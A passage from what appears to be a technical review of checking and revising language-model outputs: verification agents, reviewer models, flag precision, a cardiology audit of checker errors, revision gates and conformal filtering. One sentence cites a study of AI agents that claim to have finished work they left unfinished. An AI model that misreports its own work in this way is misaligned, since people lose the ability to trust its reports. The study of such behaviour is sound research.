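| FRAMES (200) | 69.5 | 79.5 | 3.5 to 16.5 points | 35,000 → 125,000 |
| MoNaCo (200) | 51.7 | 58.3 | 1.5 to 11.8 points | 47,000 → 288,000 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the share of questions with a correct answer that could be recovered from the saved evidence also rose, from 54.7% to 70.7%, so the improvement was not limited to lucky answers.

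On BrowseComp-Plus, verification raised the number of correct answers from 86 to 110, a net gain of 24. The width of the 95% interval depends on how many questions only one version answered correctly, so it allows a rough estimate of the changes in each direction. It implies about 42 such questions, about 33 correct only with verification and about 9 only without it. These counts give a recovery rate of about 52%, a harm rate of about 10% and a break-even accuracy of about 83%.

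Verification may not have caused all nine losses, because the two versions investigated separately and their answers could differ for other reasons. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the number of steps each research agent could take, from 20 to 50, and the system gained 12 correct answers and lost 10 others.

The higher token use came mostly from further research. Searching and reading account for 89% of the full system's prompt tokens on BrowseComp-Plus, and the verification agent for less than 3%. The gain therefore comes from combining the rejection of weak findings with further research on them. The version without verification also lacked the automatic checks for valid citations, so the experiment can't show how much the agent's judgment contributed.

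After this extra research, the verification agent accepted 101 proposals for subquestions on which it had already rejected one. Of these, 40 had a new answer, 37 had the same answer with different sources, and 24 had the same answer and the same sources.

Raising the retry limit did not always help. Accuracy was 67.3% with a limit of one, 72.0% with two, 73.3% with five and 66.0% with ten. The difference between two and five could easily be due to chance. The drop from five to ten is less likely to be due to chance (95% interval: 0.7 to 14.0 points).

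### Microsoft's Critique: a second model as reviewer

In March 2026, Microsoft introduced a similar division of work in its commercial research assistant, Researcher. One model searches for sources and drafts a report, then a second model reviews the draft and improves it through a feature called Critique. The reviewer assesses the reliability of the sources, looks for gaps and requires a citation for each key claim. Microsoft uses models from OpenAI and Anthropic for these roles.

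*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports results on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in ten fields. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the reports against a list of criteria for each task, and Microsoft ran every task five times. Critique scored 2.58 points higher on factual accuracy than the single-model version of Researcher. It gained more on breadth and depth of analysis (3.33 points) and presentation (3.04).

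These gains were statistically significant. By field, the improvement was significant in eight of ten, all except academic questions and searches for a single hard-to-find fact. But Microsoft does not report how many errors the reviewer removed or introduced, so a gain of 2.58 points could come from a few fixes and no new errors, or from many of both. The reviewer may also have raised the score by adding accurate material missing from the first report.

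The single-model version had no equivalent second pass, so the result doesn't show that a different model reviews a report better than the model that wrote it. Microsoft also reports that Critique scored 7.0 points higher overall than Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in the original DRACO paper. That comparison is between two complete products, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the review.

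A review is easier to verify when it only compares a draft with stored records. She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, describe software that checks the proofs in statistics papers and writes a report for their authors. A separate agent compares every statement in the report with the software's records. In one demonstration, it found nine problems in the first draft, including a suggested repair that no reviewing agent had proposed. Because the records are fixed, a person can look up each of the nine statements and decide whether the objection was right.

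### Separating the check from extra computation

Comparing the same draft before and after a check isolates the check's effect on the text. It doesn't show whether the extra model calls and searches would have been more useful elsewhere. The comparisons also differ in what changed besides the check.

| Comparison | Held constant | Also different |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification, draft and final answer | Model and questions | Additional model calls |
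| RARR, CRITIC, EVER and RAC, reruns | Drafting model and search engine or documents | Time and computation, which vary widely between methods |
| FactCorrector, before and after | Drafts | Length of the answers; the checking model is also the scorer |
| MECV, before and after | Summaries | Additional model calls and searches |
| PANINI-DR, verification on and off | Questions, model, documents and tools | More research after each rejection |
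| Critique and single-model Researcher | Tasks and judge | A second model and a second pass |
| Critique and Perplexity Deep Research | Tasks and judge | The entire system |

The rewrite from memory in the FactCorrector study comes closest to separating the benefit of evidence from the benefit of a second pass. However, its instructions differ from FactCorrector's and forbid copying the draft, so it isn't a true no-information control.

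Turali and colleagues tested the effect of extra computation indirectly in two ways. First, they let PANINI-DR's research agents take up to 80 steps instead of 20, with verification on in both cases. Prompt use rose to 2.8 times the original level, but accuracy rose by only 2.7 points. Second, they ran a rival system, SLEUTH, eight times per question and took its most common answer. This reached 64.7%, while PANINI-DR reached 73.3% with slightly less computation.

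Both results make it less likely that computation alone explains the 16-point gain from verification. A direct test would be to give PANINI-DR without verification the same number of tokens as the full system and let it use them for more research.

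## When the checker itself is wrong

Even a checker that consults sources can misjudge a claim. If it flags a correct claim, the reviser may introduce an error by trying to fix it.

Suppose a draft correctly states that adults may take up to four tablets a day. The checker retrieves the paragraph about children from the same leaflet, finds a limit of two, and marks the claim as false. The reviser then changes four to two, which makes the answer wrong for the adult who asked.

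Models often comply with such instructions, as in the FlipFlop experiments. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. Across three stages of training, the model changed 22% to 32% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers. The 22% to 32% range corresponds to the damage rate in the earlier formula for H.

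### Rare errors make flags unreliable

Flag precision is the share of flags that point to a real error. It can be low even if the checker rarely flags a correct claim. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a checker flags 80% of the wrong claims and 4% of the correct ones. That produces 40 justified flags and 38 false alarms, so almost half the flags are wrong.

If w is the share of claims that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

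**Flag precision = w × d ÷ (w × d + (1 − w) × f)**

The next table applies the same checker to drafts of different quality.

| Wrong claims per 1,000 | Justified flags | False alarms | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 32 | 83% |
| 50 | 40 | 38 | 51% |
| 20 | 16 | 39 | 29% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |

A checker looks more useful on a test set with many errors than it will be on good drafts. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models could recognize faulty bibliographic references. GPT-5.1 flagged 84% of the faulty references and 41% of the valid ones. Just over half the references in the main test set were faulty, so about 71% of its flags were right. If only 2% were faulty, which the researchers consider realistic for conference papers, 4% of its flags would be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at that error rate, would reach 16%, but it missed more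 than half of the faulty references.

A checker can be precise even when errors are rare. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews, 20 of which contained hallucinations. A Qwen3-32B model trained for the task found all 20 but flagged 272 reviews in total, so 7% of its flags were right. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 and wrongly flagged about three sound reviews (0.3%).

### An audit of 606 flags

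Evaluations often count every flag as a detected error. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid tested that assumption in the cardiology study mentioned earlier, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026). They wrote 160 questions with the help of a language model, and a practicing internist reviewed them all. Of these, 100 described a patient from a published case report and 60 asked for facts.

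GPT-5.4, instructed not to hedge, answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split the answers into claims and compared each general medical claim with five passages from European Society of Cardiology guidelines. If GPT-4.1-mini marked a claim as refuted, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, for up to three rounds.

The researchers compared four retrieval settings. The first kept most guideline tables whole, and the second split them into smaller passages. The third also limited the search to the relevant guideline, and the fourth to the relevant section. They ran each setting three times, producing 1,920 final answers (160 × 4 × 3). Within a run, all four settings started from the same draft.

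In the first round, the checker refuted 606 claims, counting repeats across settings and runs. Only 160 of these were distinct, and it is a coincidence that there were also 160 questions. The researchers audited all 606 by hand, and the internist confirmed the ones they had labeled as true hallucinations.

| Result of the audit | Flags | Share of flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% | 59 |
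| Checker error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% | 75 |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 | 8% | 18 |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% | 8 |

Flag precision was between 45% and 51% in the four settings. If claims from a different version of the guideline also count as errors, overall precision rises from 47% to 53%. Counting each distinct claim once lowers overall precision to 37%, because actual hallucinations triggered more repeated flags than correct claims did.

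The false-alarm rate was nevertheless low. The checker accepted 14,274 claims, and if that count also comes from the first round, the checker wrongly refuted less than 2% of the correct claims. Even this low rate made about half the flags wrong because few of the claims were false, as in the invented example.

Most of the real hallucinations were nearly correct. Of the 59 distinct ones, 25 gave a wrong number, such as a threshold or dose, and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six attributed invented content to the guideline. A checker must be sensitive to small differences to catch such errors, which probably also makes it more likely to flag harmless changes in wording.

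It can also be hard to tell whether a source contradicts a claim or just doesn't mention it. In *LLMpedia* (2026), human experts agreed with a model's "refuted" verdicts less often than with its other verdicts. They accepted 82% of 33 refutations based on Wikipedia and 70% of ten based on other web pages.

### What correction did to the flagged claims

Masimov and colleagues also followed each distinct claim through the correction rounds.

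| Outcome | 59 true hallucinations | 75 wrongly flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to a more defensible claim | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes across settings or runs | 2 | 5 |

Correction cleanly fixed 64% of the hallucinations and turned 20% of the wrongly flagged claims into errors. Overall, it fixed more claims than it made wrong. But another 17 correct claims lost some of their content because the reviser weakened them until the checker stopped flagging them.

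After the last round, the final answers still contained 76 claims that the checker refuted. Of these, 27 were correct claims and 49 were genuine errors:

- 26 were hallucinations from the draft that correction had not resolved.
- 17 were errors that correction had introduced.
- 3 came from a different version of the guideline.
- 3 were other new errors.

Correction therefore introduced 35% of the genuine errors that the checker still flagged. This count excludes any new errors that the checker accepted, so correction may have introduced more errors in total.

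### Why acceptance does not mean correctness

Across the four settings, 85% to 95% of the correction loops ended without a refuted claim. Masimov and colleagues call this convergence and warn that it does not show the answers are correct. The reviser may have fixed the claim or weakened it, or the checker may have missed an error.

Every additional round gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong claim. Suppose the reviser keeps producing wrong versions and the checker has a 20% chance of accepting each one. The chance that it has accepted one is 20% after one attempt, 36% after two and 49% after three. The loop stops at the first acceptance, so no later round corrects the mistake.

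*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), which studied edits to drawings written as code, also found that wrong acceptances were especially harmful because they ended correction too early. It recommends conservative stopping rules. Having the checker work out its own answer first doesn't solve the problem, because the checker can accept drafts that repeat its own mistakes (Gozel, 2026, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*).

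*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) proposes a rule that limits how often a loop accepts a wrong attempt. The rule needs records of past loops in which a test more reliable than the checker labeled every attempt as correct or wrong. For each new attempt, it compares the checker's recent scores with the scores that wrong attempts received at the same stage. It accepts the attempt only if a wrong one would rarely score so well, and it accounts for the added chance of a wrong acceptance with each round.

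If the new loop resembles the past ones, the rule keeps the expected share of accepted attempts that are wrong below a chosen limit. The researchers tested it in a simulation where the checker became less reliable with every round. With a limit of 10%, the average share was 8.2%. A builder has to collect correctly labeled records first, and outdated records would no longer support the guarantee.

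### Testing the claim of a tenfold reduction

The cardiology paper concludes that the check reduced hallucinated content by roughly a factor of ten. It compares 284 hallucinated claims in the first round with 32 final answers that contained a genuine error (1.7% of all answers), so the two counts use different units. Counted in claims, the reduction is from 284 to 49, or a factor of about six.

Both comparisons also leave out errors the checker never flagged. A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct hallucinations. That share may be too high, because the 59 include only hallucinations the checker flagged at least once. But each run seems to have started from a new draft, so some of the hallucinations a run "missed" may not have been in its draft.

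To estimate how many errors the checker had accepted, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. Five were wrong. The sample deliberately included many claims that a second checker had disputed, and adjusting for this gives an error rate of 3.2%. That is about 452 errors among all 14,274 accepted claims, with a 95% interval of 95 to 963.

| What is counted | Before correction | After correction | Reduction |
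|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's comparison | 284 claims | 32 answers | The units differ |
| Flagged errors, in claims | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| Flagged errors plus the estimated 452 accepted ones | 736 | 501 | 32% |

The 32% is a rough estimate. It assumes that all the accepted errors stayed in the final answers, and the interval for their number allows a reduction of 19% to 62%. The audit also used a different criterion (whether a claim contradicted the guideline) from the blind review (whether it was clinically correct). Even so, a tenfold reduction in all errors is implausible.

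The 1.7% figure has the same problem. If each of the 452 errors were in a different answer, about 24% of the final answers would contain one. The share would be lower if some answers contained several errors, but probably still far above 1.7%.

### Loops that do not settle

A reviser and a checker can also disagree indefinitely. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) used language models to decide whether clinical notes documented any of six symptoms or a family history of colorectal cancer. A checker compared each of 4,033 yes/no labels with the note and sent 367 to a reviser, for up to five rounds.

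| Outcome of revision | Labels |
|---|---|
| Settled without a change | 226 |
| Settled with a changed label | 80 |
| Still switching between yes and no after five rounds | 59 |
| Technical error | 2 |

The system referred the last two groups, 1.5% of all labels, to a person. Overall, the check changed 98 labels from wrong to correct and 35 from correct to wrong. The published precision and recall imply that about 360 draft labels were wrong, so the recovery rate was about 27% and the harm rate about 1%.

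But those counts include about 50 labels that were still switching when the loop ended, since only 80 of the 133 labels the check changed had settled. A label that switches in each of five rounds ends up as the opposite of the draft label, but after four rounds it would match the draft. The final answer in these cases depends on an arbitrary limit on the number of rounds, which is a good reason to refer them to a person.

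The results also varied with the accuracy of the drafts. For rectal pain, 47% of the draft's positive labels were right, and the check fixed 43 labels and made 8 correct ones wrong. For diarrhea, constipation and weight loss, 89% to 94% of the positive labels were right. There the check fixed 7 labels and made 15 correct ones wrong.

*Sage* (2026) translates mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean. It gives the reviser a list of earlier failed attempts and the reasons they failed, which is another way to keep the reviser from alternating between the same two fixes.

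### Verdicts that change between runs

Of the hallucinations the checker caught in each retrieval setting of the cardiology study, it flagged only about 12% in all three runs. Differences between the drafts may explain part of this inconsistency. Studies that repeat a judgment on identical text isolate the part that comes from the checker itself.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the same 50 pairs of answers ten times, at a setting meant to minimize randomness. On average, 6.4% of the verdicts flipped, and the model gave inconsistent verdicts on ten of the 50 pairs. The overall winner was the same every time. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of individual outcomes changed when researchers repeated an unchanged evaluation, but the total score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

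Both studies asked which of two answers was better, and such comparisons may be less stable than verdicts on single claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a clearer question: whether an AI agent that had left a review unfinished admitted this, omitted it or claimed to have finished. The model judged each of 774 cases eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of them. In the other 8.9%, the verdict varied between runs, which matters for a check that acts on each verdict separately, even if the total is stable.

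### Better evidence and repeated checks

In the cardiology study, limiting the search to the right guideline and section slightly raised flag precision, from 45–47% to 51%, and the number of distinct hallucinations caught, from 42 or 43 to 47. However, the system was given the section each question came from. A deployed system would have to identify the section itself, and choosing the wrong one could exclude the relevant evidence.

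More searches can also cause more false alarms. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search databases for each reference, it caught 97% of the faulty ones, up from 84%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, even though each database lacks some real papers.

A program that checked each reference first and passed only uncertain cases to a model did much better. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this combination caught 99% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged about 4% of the sound ones. If 2% of references were faulty, about 35% of its flags would be right. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the benchmark.

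False-alarm rates can also change after a builder measures them. Without database searches, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of valid references to papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% for older papers, probably because it didn't recognize the newer ones. Claude Opus 4.7's rate on the same test set rose from 7% in May 2026 to 15% in September.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, compared several ways to use more computation to reach a verdict. Every checker received the same evidence for 300 claims. A small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, gave the right verdict on 186. When it judged each claim five times, with the evidence passages in a different order each time, the majority verdict was right on 196. The vote corrected 17 wrong verdicts but made 7 correct ones wrong.

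A larger model of the same family was right on only 156 claims, mainly because it more often answered that the evidence was insufficient. In another procedure, models proposed evidence for and against a claim, and another model audited it. Letting this procedure override the small model raised the score to 195, about the same as the vote at a similar cost, but it also overturned seven correct verdicts. Using an auditor from a different developer didn't make the procedure's verdicts more reliable.

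Running a checker several times can catch more errors if the system acts on a flag from any run. In the cardiology study, combining three runs raised the share of distinct hallucinations caught to between 71% and 80%, but this also collects the false alarms from all three. Requiring runs to agree can reduce false alarms. Claims flagged in all four retrieval settings were true hallucinations in 56% of cases, compared with 26% for claims flagged in only one.

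### A second checker and human review

Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 recheck the 606 flagged claims against the same passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations but upheld 113 of the 235 wrong refutations. Acting only on claims that both checkers refuted would have halved the clear checker errors and raised flag precision from 47% to 61%, but it would also have missed 50 true hallucinations. The audit may have mislabeled some of the 113, and the researchers recommend reexamining them.

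Requiring more checkers to agree before accepting an answer lets fewer unsupported answers through but rejects more supported ones. *A²Search* (2025) used four models to judge whether evidence supported candidate answers, and human reviewers then examined samples of the accepted answers.

| Models that had to accept the answer | Reviewers agreed | Share of candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 64% | 27% |
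| At least 2 | 79% | 17% |
| At least 3 | 96% | 9% |
| All 4 | 99% | 5% |

A second checker should not automatically overrule the first. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) paired language models with a smaller model trained to judge whether a passage supports a statement. When a language model and the smaller model agreed, their verdict was right 78% to 91% of the time, but they agreed on only 31% to 38% of the claims. A rule that let the smaller model overrule Qwen3, one of the language models, in some disagreements corrected 11 wrong verdicts but made 133 correct ones wrong.

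Using a different model as the checker can also add false alarms. In Song's experiment with planted errors, reviewer models from other developers sometimes flagged real features or tools as nonexistent, perhaps because these were missing from their training data. By an unvalidated keyword count, such flags made up 136 of these reviewers' 1,995 false alarms.

Disagreement is more useful for deciding which answers a person should review. In *COMED* (2026), strong disagreement from the checkers pointed to a confidently wrong answer in 66% of cases on average. But in some of the test settings, more than 60% of all answers were confidently wrong, so disagreement added little information there.

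The difference was clearer in the cardiology study, where the internist found errors in 3 of the 11 accepted claims that the second checker had disputed, but in only 2 of the 89 on which both checkers agreed. Reviewing disputed claims first therefore makes good use of an expert's time, although 11 claims are too few to estimate their error rate precisely.

An expert who reviewed only the claims on which the checkers disagreed would still miss about two thirds of the accepted errors. The 100 reviewed claims came from a sample of 300, in which the checkers agreed on 289 and disagreed on 11. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong. At the error rate found among the 89 reviewed claims where the checkers agreed, about six or seven of the 289 would also be wrong.

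## When to intervene, and whether to rewrite, delete or flag

Most systems can't send every doubtful claim to an expert, so software has to decide which drafts to revise and what to do with each doubtful claim. Both decisions affect how many correct answers the check damages.

### Deciding before or after the revision

A gate decides whether the system should write a revision at all. It can use only what is available before revision, such as how confident the model was in its wording or whether the draft contains a readable answer. An acceptance rule, such as FactCorrector's, chooses between the draft and a revision the system has already written. It can use more information than a gate, but it doesn't save the computation needed to write the revision.

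A gate has to predict whether revision will help, not only whether the draft is wrong, because a wrong draft may still be wrong after revision.

A system without a gate can either never revise or always revise. A gate is useful for accuracy only if it beats both of these policies, and Zhang gives a formula for each comparison:

- **Gain over never revising** = (fixes let through − correct-to-wrong changes let through) ÷ all cases
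- **Gain over always revising** = (correct-to-wrong changes blocked − fixes blocked) ÷ all cases

Comparing a gate only with unrevised drafts overstates its benefit, because the difference includes the gain from revision itself. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 17.4% without revision, 43.0% when every answer was revised, and 43.6% with a gate, so the gate added only 0.6 of the 26.2 points gained. Zhang's counts imply that the gate blocked 20 of the 44 revisions that made a correct answer wrong and 12 of the 381 that made a wrong answer correct.

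### Where gates helped

Zhang trained the gates on drafts for which the effect of revision was known. The gates used the model's confidence, the draft's length and format, and whether the stated answer matched the one the model rated most probable. The table shows accuracy in percent for five combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
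| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

Without the gate, revision lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ. With the gate, revision corrected 276 wrong answers and made 106 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 5.2 points. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the gate left accuracy unchanged, while always revising would have raised it by 27.6 points.

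The next table counts how often a gate beat the simple policies.

| Task | Gates tested | Beat never revising | Beat both policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 25 | 21 | 19 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 15 | 5 |
| Corr2Cause | 25 | 15 | 5 |

Gates did best on BoolQ, where revision lowered accuracy most often and a gate could therefore prevent the most harm. Some wins were negligible. In four of the five wins on GSM8K, the gate beat the better simple policy by less than 0.1 points, or one question in 1,319. Gates also saved little computation outside BoolQ. Compared with always revising, they reduced generated revision text by a median of 57% on BoolQ, 8% on GSM8K and 3% on Corr2Cause.

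Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory. The surviving records don't link every result to a saved gate configuration or show that the questions used to tune each gate were separate from those used to score it. A gate tuned on its own test questions would look better than it is. The 86.0% for Qwen2.5-7B is therefore a good reason to test a gate, but not a reliable estimate of how one would perform on new questions.

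A builder could also choose among the three policies separately for each model and task. In Zhang's records, the policy chosen this way still scored below the unrevised drafts in 10 of 82 combinations of model and task.

An acceptance rule can protect the draft from an unusable revision. In a separate GSM8K test, Zhang asked Olmo-3.1-32B to reply "KEEP" or "CHANGE" and give a final answer. Accuracy was 47.5% before this step and 48.6% when the system followed the model's decision. It was 26.8% when Zhang scored only the answer in the second response, probably because many of those responses had no answer in a readable form.

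### Five ways to handle a doubtful claim

Suppose a draft gives the correct opening year for the old lighthouse at Port Ellery but lists its height as 31 meters, and the checker finds a height of 34 meters on the museum's page. The system has five options.

| Action | What the user sees | If the draft's height was wrong | If the draft's height was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | "It is 34 meters tall." | The error is fixed. | A correct claim becomes wrong. |
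| Delete | The opening year only | The error is gone, but so is the height. | A correct claim is lost. |
| Weaken | "It is more than 30 meters tall." | The claim is now true but less precise. | The claim is still true but less precise. |
| Flag | "It is 31 meters tall (the museum gives 34)." | The error remains, with a warning. | The claim survives, but the user may doubt it. |
| Withhold | No answer | The error is gone, and so is the correct year. | Two correct claims are lost. |

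Only rewriting can supply the right height, but it is also the most likely to replace a correct height with a wrong one. How much the reviser is free to change makes a large difference. Huang compares RARR with EFEC, a model trained to edit claims, on the same drafts and evidence. On one set of questions, EFEC raised the score for how well the sources supported the text by 12.9 points, and RARR by 8.0. But EFEC preserved the draft's full intent in only 16% of cases, compared with 90% for RARR.

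Weakening a claim works well when the less precise version is still useful. "More than 30 meters" is precise enough for a visitor deciding whether the tower is worth a detour, but not for someone ordering scaffolding. Weakening can also remove information from correct claims, as it did in the cardiology audit.

Flagging preserves the draft's content and leaves the decision to the reader, so its value depends on how readers respond. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested a similar effect by having AI models read other models' answers about whether anyone had already studied a research question that was in fact still open. The simulated readers advised the researcher to explain what the project would add. They did so in 84% of cases when the answer did not clearly state that the question was open, and in 23% when it did. They almost never recommended dropping the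 project. Although the readers were simulated, the result suggests that an unnecessary warning can make a correct finding seem weaker.

Withholding whole answers lowers the number of errors even if the system chooses them badly. Huang separates three quantities:

**Errors per question asked = share of questions answered × error rate among the answers given**

Suppose 20% of a system's answers are wrong, and it withholds half of all its answers at random. Errors fall from 20 to 10 per 100 questions, but correct answers also fall, from 80 to 40, and 20% of the answers users receive are still wrong. Reporting only errors per question would make this look like a success.

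A partial answer often avoids much of this loss. Huang notes that if a document gives an event's location but not its date, the system can state the location and withhold only the date.

### Conformal factuality: deleting claims to meet a target

A system that deletes doubtful claims has to decide how much doubt is too much. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set this threshold from labeled examples. The method has four steps:

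1. **Score the claims.** The system splits each answer into claims and scores how likely each one is to be correct. One of their scoring methods has the model answer the question five more times and counts how many of the new answers contain the claim.
2. **Label past answers.** People mark every claim in a set of calibration answers as correct or wrong. For each answer, the builder notes the highest score that any wrong claim received. A filter has to delete everything up to that score to remove all the errors.
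3. **Set the threshold.** The builder sorts these scores from lowest to highest and picks one according to the target.
4. **Filter new answers.** The system deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold and joins the rest into a text.

If there are n calibration answers and the builder accepts an error rate of α, the position of the threshold in the sorted list is

**(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up**

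Suppose a builder labels nine answers and wants at least 80% of filtered answers to contain no wrong claim. The highest-scoring wrong claims in the nine answers have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.85. The threshold is the score at position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8 in this list, which is 0.62.

This works because the score of a new answer's highest-scoring wrong claim is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps before, between and after the nine known scores. Eight of those gaps are below 0.62, and if the score falls in one of them, the filter removes that claim and every other wrong one.

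The argument requires the calibration answers and the new answers to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds if both are random draws from the same stream of questions, answered by the same system. It may fail if the calibration answers come from last year's model or from a different group of users.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets and questions. It doesn't give every answer an 80% chance of being free of errors, and the rate can be much lower for one topic than for another. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for subgroups of questions. The guarantee also depends on the labels. If the people or models labeling the claims accept a false one, the filter may learn to accept similar claims.

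The guarantee also doesn't limit how much the filter deletes. An empty answer contains no wrong claims, so it counts as a success. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) points out that a filter could meet its target by discarding most claims. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the share of empty answers alongside the factuality rate.

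Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. In biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of answers without a wrong claim from about 25% to about 80%. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points.

### Tests of conformal filtering in 2026

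Later tests with stricter targets found much larger losses. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the filter to systems that search several times before answering. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) let the model decide when to search again and included the newer GPT-6 Luna. Both studies used 60 questions per dataset, 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table shows some of the results, in percent, for a target of 95%.

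| Model and questions | Answers with any content left | Claims kept | Answers with content that were fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 9.7 | 4.4 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | 48.4 | 31.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17.2 | 10.7 | 89.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36.5 | 23.6 | 95.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51.2 | 43.2 | 95.6 |

In the first row, the filter met its target because 96.4% of answers contained no unsupported claim, but that figure includes the 90.3% of answers that were empty. Only about 6% had any content and were fully supported. Without the filter, at least 55% of answers were fully supported in every combination of model and dataset in that study. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, the filter reduced the share of questions that received a fully supported answer from 65% to about 15%.

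The small calibration sets partly explain these losses. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the formula sets the threshold at the 30th score, which is the highest in the list. A single calibration answer with a high-scoring unsupported claim can therefore raise the threshold enough to remove nearly every claim. With fewer than 19 calibration answers, the method can reach a 95% guarantee only by deleting every claim.

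Both studies scored a claim by its similarity to the retrieved passages and by those passages' similarity to the search query, so a false statement about the right subject can score well on both. For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, raising the target from 85% to 95% removed most of the remaining claims, but the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported fell slightly, from 74% to 72%. The models also labeled the claims in their own answers, so any labeling errors affect the support rates.

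In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the exchangeability condition fails. They calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on answers from smaller models. Factuality could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some correct claims in the test answers with plausible false ones.

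Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the target rate, but left many more answers empty. A builder who expects the mix of errors to change therefore has to choose between losing the guarantee and filtering more heavily. More encouragingly, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims as well as much larger language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

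### How deletion can make an answer worse

Deleting a claim can mislead the reader even if everything left in the answer is true. Suppose a draft reads, "The ferry runs until 9 p.m. On Sundays the last boat leaves at 4 p.m." The checker finds support for the first sentence in the timetable but misses the note about Sundays, so the system deletes the second sentence. The timetable supports the remaining sentence, but a Sunday traveler who relies on it could miss the last boat.

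Deletion can also remove the part the user asked for. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number i. It got one of them wrong and reached 3i instead of i. The filter removed the errors, leaving correct intermediate steps but no final result. A reviser could have corrected the sum instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues propose a measure that detects this kind of loss. An answer has "sufficient correctness" if it contains enough correct information to answer the question. To isolate the filter's effect, they take only the sufficiently correct drafts and count how many remain so after filtering. A draft fails if the filter removes the one claim that answers the question, but not if it removes only correct, incidental claims. Retention counts both losses equally, so the two measures are most useful together.

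### Combining several actions: AtomCite

A system doesn't have to treat every doubtful claim the same way. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomCite*, describe a check for answers that cite pages of a long document. It compares each claim with the text and the image of the cited page and then follows fixed rules:

- If the page supports the claim, the system keeps it.
- If a page up to two pages away supports it, the system corrects the page number.
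- If none of these pages supports it, the system deletes the claim.
- If the text and the image clearly conflict, the system keeps the claim and flags it.

The main test used 928 claims with their citations. Most had planted errors, so only 34.3% of the citations were correct at the start. Qian and colleagues ran AtomCite with models from three developers. They also tested their own versions of RARR and CiteFix, a method that only replaces citations.

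| Check | Correct citations afterwards | Correct claims kept | Errors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomCite | 87–90% | 92–93% | 94–95% |
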